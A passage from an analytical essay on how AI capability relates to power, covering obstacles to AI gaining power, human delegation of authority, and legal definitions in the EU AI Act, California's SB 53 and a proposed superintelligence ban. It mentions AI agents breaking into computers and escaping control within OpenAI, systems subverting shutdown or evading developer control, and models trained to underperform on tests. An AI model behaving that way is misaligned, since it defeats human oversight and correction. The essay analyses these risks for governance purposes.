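Psychologists have much more data on how human ability relates to success. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and Leadership*, combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, after correcting for studies that covered only a narrow range of ability. Strenze (2007), in *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success*, combined studies that followed people over time and found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and later income. Intelligence did not predict success much better than school grades or parents' social position did.

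These relationships are real but modest. If each trait follows a bell curve, a person more intelligent than 98% of the population would on average rank above about 70% of people in leadership and about 66% in income. These numbers fit well with Patel's view that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

But it is risky to extend these numbers to machines. AI systems lack the rights that let highly intelligent people own companies, sign contracts and stand for office, so the human figures may overstate what an AI system's intelligence would bring it. The figures may also understate this, because an AI system could work at a hundred times the normal human speed or run as ten thousand copies, and a correlation among people is not a reliable guide to an agent so far outside the human range.

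The studies also measured general intelligence, whereas Carlsmith chose his tasks because they bring power. Skill at persuasion or political strategy presumably predicts leadership better than a reasoning test score does. The studies are therefore stronger evidence against an argument that starts from a list of mental abilities than against one that starts from tasks like Carlsmith's.

### Four obstacles between performance and power

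The AI systems in these cases gained only a limited amount because they did not own the results of their work, needed somebody's permission, faced opposition from other people or systems, or lacked the physical means to act.

| Task | Who gained | What limited the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Save the Children | Ownership: the charity got the donations |
| Changing opinions | Whoever chose the position | Permission: listeners have to agree to talk. Opposition: rivals can use similar systems |
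| Forecasting hurricanes | The public, forecasters and Google | Permission: the center issues the forecast. Physical means: the model cannot evacuate anyone |
| Prescribing for acne | Patients and Nolla | Permission: the state sets the stages. Ownership: the company gets the fees |
| Breaking into computers | The agents, at least briefly | Opposition: defenders can find and remove intruders |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI system's effects depend on what it can do, what people permit it to do, and what safeguards surround it. They warn against treating exceptional performance on a mental task as evidence of a complete path to human extinction.

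Some of these obstacles are easier to overcome than others. Ownership and permission depend on people who enforce them, so a system that is good at persuasion or hacking may get around them. A lack of physical means is harder to overcome in these ways, but a system with money could hire people who have those means. Opposition may become stronger as other people's AI systems improve.

The protection these four obstacles provide depends heavily on whether getting past one helps with the others. Suppose each independently stops 80% of attempts to gain power. Only about 0.2% of attempts would get past all four. Now suppose that a system which gets its own money can buy its way past much of the rest, so that each remaining obstacle stops only 20% of attempts. About 10% would then succeed (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), roughly 64 times as many. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why having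 several obstacles is less reassuring if they are closely connected.

In the July break-ins, the same skill overcame both a lack of permission and opposition. In the other cases, people gave the AI system a task and kept most of what it produced. As far as anyone knows, none of those systems was trying to gain power for itself, so these cases show what an AI system gains by default from skilled work. They are much weaker evidence about what a system could gain if it tried.

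### Whether people will hand over authority

Someone who expects AI to become powerful could accept everything in the table and call the obstacles temporary. A lack of permission stops a system only until somebody grants it, and people have good reasons to grant it to a system that works better or more cheaply than they do. Carlsmith's clever chimpanzees gained influence this way. Utah extended permission from renewals to new prescriptions within a year, despite opposition from most of its medical board.

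Narayanan and Kapoor would expect organisations to grant authority gradually and to keep control of it. The same facts fit their view. Utah set conditions for each stage, and DeepMind's model beat the official forecasts for two seasons without gaining the right to issue them. Both sides expect successful systems to get more authority, so evidence that they do will not settle the disagreement.

Comparing places with different rules would be more informative. Suppose the same acne program, with the same error rate, is available to Utah, which lets it prescribe, and to a neighbouring state that does not. If the neighbouring state also allows it within a few years, performance or price is probably driving the decision. If the difference lasts, rules can prevent a capable program from gaining power even when the benefits of giving it that power are obvious.

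A person with formal authority over a decision has in effect handed it over if they approve everything. In medicine, this can be tested by mixing deliberately wrong prescriptions in with the program's prescriptions that physicians review. Physicians who catch 48 out of 50 still control the outcome, but if they catch only five, the program controls it, even though the physicians sign the forms. A high rate of agreement between physicians and the program wouldn't settle who is in control, because it could mean either that the program is excellent or that nobody is checking.

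Hurricane forecasts allow a similar test without any deception, because researchers can compare the model's path, the official path and the path the storm took. If forecasters are giving up their own judgement, their forecasts should move closer to the model's each season, even for storms that the model gets wrong. If they are using the model as one good tool among several, they should do better than it a fair number of the times they depart from it. In 2026 the official forecasts of storms' paths were less accurate on average than the model's, which gives the center a reason to depart from the model less often. Whether it should depends partly on how much the people who order evacuations value a steadier forecast.

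Another difference is whether people can take authority back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because humans may keep the right to decide and the means to replace a system. Nolla's exemption ends after 12 months unless Utah extends it, a decision the state will face around the end of 2027. If the results are good, we would learn little from an extension, because both sides would expect it. It would be much more worrying if a program had bad results and kept its authority because too many patients had come to depend on it.

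## What the choice of definition changes in safety rules and law

Utah's officials set conditions for one program at a time, so they never needed a general definition of AI capability. Legislators who want to cover every advanced model do need one, and its wording determines which developers the law binds. If they leave a term such as "advanced AI" undefined, many courts will give it its ordinary meaning, which may differ from the meaning specialists use.

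*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and related ideas. It sorts them into four approaches, three of which roughly match the kinds of definition in Carlsmith's report.

| Approach | What it describes | Example | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | What the system is like | AGI | Task-neutral |
| Development | How people build it | Frontier model, defined by training computation | None |
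| Societal change | What it does to the world | Transformative AI | Impact-based |
| Risk | Critical capabilities it has or gives its users | APS system | Power-based |

The best definition depends on whether the goal is to build AI, study its effects or regulate it. For regulation, the review generally favours definitions based on societal impacts or capabilities. However, with a definition based on impacts, officials may be unable to tell that a system is transformative until it has spread through the economy.

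The review takes most of its criteria for a good legal definition from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. The definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Another proposed criterion is that people can tell in advance whether a model will fall under the rule, ideally before anyone builds it. These criteria can conflict. For example, the definition "any model that could help to cause a catastrophe" leaves out very little that matters, but a developer would struggle to know whether it applied to their model.

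Lawmakers often deal with this by regulating a proxy that is easier to identify than the danger itself. The review gives examples of proxies that failed. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, but it banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space and bring them down before they completed an orbit, which technically did not violate the ban. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries.

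### Counting computation and comparing models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition does not specify which tasks count, so a model could presumably meet it through mathematics and translation.

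The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model still poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer operations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European presumption but not be a frontier model in California. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure.

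Computation meets the criterion of being clear in advance better than any test of skill, because a developer plans how much to use before training begins. But *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that the amount of computation may not correspond reliably to the capabilities that matter. For example, Moonshot's two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro presumably took similar amounts of computation but differed in hacking skill.

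The relationship between computation and skill can also change over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of skill every year, a model as skilled as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only about 6 × 10^24 in four years, which is below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

Comparing a model with the most advanced ones avoids a fixed number but can leave out older models that are still harmful. A model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus might be the best in the world in January and far behind ten others by December. It would no longer match the most advanced models, but it would give the amateur the same help as before. The review raises this concern about any definition tied to a moving frontier. In Europe, the presumption based on computation would close some of the gap.

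When a model falls in the rankings, the danger of its use for hacking might fall too, as Drexler would expect, because defenders can use newer models. But the European definition compares models with each other, not with anyone's defences, so a lower ranking would reflect lower danger only if defenders were actually using the better models.

### Thresholds stated as harm

SB 53 uses a very different kind of definition for the risks that large developers must assess. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control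 of its developer or user.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by harm rather than by power in general. A model that made its owner the richest company in the world would perform a power-granting task in Carlsmith's sense, but it would pose no catastrophic risk under SB 53 unless it also endangered people or property.

AI companies have written similar thresholds into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rated a model's hacking capability "High" if the model removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A tester can't apply either phrase by examining the model alone. Whether a target is reasonably hardened depends on how well organisations generally protect themselves, and a vulnerability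 stops being operationally relevant once everyone has fixed it.

Google DeepMind went further in this direction in its September 2025 framework, asking whether a model would help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Both approaches resemble the rule of thumb that Shevlane and colleagues proposed.

Anthropic's 2025 policy mixes different kinds of definition in one set of thresholds. One threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Like Carlsmith's definition, this compares a system with people at a task, but it uses a junior employee instead of the best humans. The next threshold up was the ability to dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capability, which is much closer to an impact-based definition. An evaluator can test the junior researcher's tasks one by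 one, but to show that a model could dramatically speed up a whole field, they must also judge what else is holding the field back, such as a shortage of chips.

### One model before and after a repair

The difference between a score and a threshold stated in terms of harm is easiest to see when the model stays the same and the world changes. The figures in this example are invented, except for SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

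Ten million computers run the same program. Testers keep an archived copy with 200 known flaws. An attacker who can exploit one of these flaws can break into any computer where that flaw has not been repaired, and each break-in does $500 of damage on average. Model A finds 160 of the flaws, and a weaker model, B, finds 60.

The program's makers then release an update that repairs every flaw A found, and owners install it on nine million of the ten million computers. The table compares a rule covering any model that scores at least 50% on the archived copy with one covering any model that could enable at least $1 billion of damage.

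| | Model A before the repair | Model A after the repair | Model B before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the archived copy | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Computers an attacker could enter | 10 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Possible damage | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Covered by the score rule? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covered by the harm rule? | Yes | No | Yes |

The score rule wrongly continues to cover A after the repair has removed most of the danger. It also never covers B, even though before the repair B could enable as much damage as A. Lowering the pass mark to 30% would cover B, but it would also cover every other model at that level after the repair.

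The harm rule gets all three cases right, but only because the table supplies the facts. Real testers would have to estimate how many people would install the update and how much damage each break-in would do. If the million computers without the update were mostly in hospitals, the average damage might be $2,500 rather than $500, which would bring the total to $2.5 billion and keep A over the threshold. Testers would also have to try A on the repaired program, because if it found one new flaw there, all ten million computers would be vulnerable again.

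A tester can apply the score rule before release without knowing anything about the outside world, and another tester with the same archived copy should get about the same answer. The harm rule matches the law's purpose, but before release a tester can only estimate whether a model meets it, and that estimate can go out of date. This is particularly awkward for open-weight models, because a developer can't take a model back after releasing it, even if the estimate changes.

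The rules also give developers different incentives. Under the harm rule, A's developer could report the flaws privately, wait until most people had installed the update, and then release the model. The score rule gives the developer no reason to do this, because the score stays at 80% however many computers have been updated. The developer might instead train the model to do badly on that particular test, much as the Soviet Union kept its system out of orbit.

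### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, combines most of these approaches. It would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause work on other advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026) judged in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

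*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as in the European presumption. The permanent ban would cover any system that meets either of two tests, one task-neutral and one based on power.

The task-neutral test compares the system with humans, and it seems to have become harder to meet. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. According to Stan, the bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that equalled people at 70 tasks out of 100 and beat them at the other 30 would meet the earlier standard but not the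 later one.

The power-based test covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An argument about risk that used such a definition could be criticized as circular. A law can use one without this problem, because legislators can forbid something without showing that anyone will ever build it.

To prove a violation, a prosecutor would have to show that a system could defeat every government and army that opposed it, along with any AI systems on their side, and nobody could run that test. A court would also have to decide whether the law covers ability or ableness, in Morriss's sense. A developer could comply with a law that covered only ableness by unplugging the system, while a law that covered ability would require the court to decide what the system would achieve if it were plugged in.

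The bill partly avoids this problem by also banning systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such characteristics and that a system with any one of them would be banned. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

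Several of these traits also appear on the list that Shevlane and colleagues drew up for testing models. They are much easier to look for than the ability to disempower humanity, and they would cover a specialist system that was superhuman at hacking and poor at everything else. But a ban based on them would be very broad, because even a model that can bluff at poker has some capacity to deceive humans.

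Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The bill's sponsors said in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and the bill lists both traits. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. People could disagree about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers a system that simply automates it.

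The bill would pause work on today's most advanced systems only until the department had set its rules, while the ban on precursor traits is part of the permanent prohibition. A supporter therefore could not defend the ban by pointing to the pause as evidence that the bill is meant to stop these systems for good. Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but a model that could speed up medical research might well be able to speed up AI research too.

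The bill also makes it hard for developers to know in advance whether they will break the law. It would forbid developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a listed trait. A developer may discover that a model has such a trait only after building it, and would by then already possess it. The criminal penalties, which can reach 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A cautious developer would have to stay well below the level at which a trait might appear, without knowing exactly what that level is.

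### Escape from human control

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the aim was to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". But neither test for superintelligence includes escape from human control. Both concern what a system can do, and a system could pass either one while obeying its owner perfectly. Conversely, the agents that escaped control within OpenAI were nowhere near able to disempower humanity.

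The sponsors have dealt with escape separately, and not always in the same way. In their summary, Sanders and Casar list "subverting shutdown commands" among the dangerous capabilities whose removal the new department would supervise, so a developer might be able to keep a system after removing the capability. But Sanders's office said in a statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, that the bill would outlaw systems with such abilities. SB 53 is clearer because it names evading the control of the developer or user as one route to catastrophic risk, but it counts such an escape only when there is a risk of mass casualties or very costly damage.

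### Deciding whom to examine and what to forbid

How much a bad definition matters depends on what happens to the systems it covers. In Europe and California, a count of operations mostly determines which developers have to examine their models more closely, and a definition based on risk or harm then specifies what they should look for. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a system with a listed trait is illegal for that reason alone.

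Suppose that five of 200 models are dangerous. A high threshold covers 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones, and a lower threshold covers 60, including all five. If covered models only have to be examined, at $1 million each, the lower threshold costs an extra $40 million and catches the fifth dangerous model, which is probably worth the money. If covered models are banned, the lower threshold prohibits 55 harmless models instead of 16.

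The kind of condition Carlsmith prefers, one that nearly every dangerous system meets, therefore suits a rule about whom to examine. A ban needs something closer to a sufficient condition. The bill's power-based test is closer to one than the precursor traits are, but it would also be the hardest test to prove in court.

When a proxy is used to select models for examination, someone still has to judge the harm. Under SB 53, the developer makes the first assessment and chooses the thresholds in its own framework. A developer with a finished model has an interest in a low estimate. In the repair example, it could bring Model A under the threshold just by assuming that people would install the update quickly.

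A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the assumptions that every developer must use, such as that a tenth of computers will still lack an update after three months. Outsiders could then check the calculation. The regulator could also replace the archived program with a current one every few months, so that the score would fall as people repaired flaws. But a current copy would not show how many computers still lacked the update, and someone would have to keep the test and the assumptions up to date. American officials changed even their single-number definition of a high-performance computer six times in a decade.
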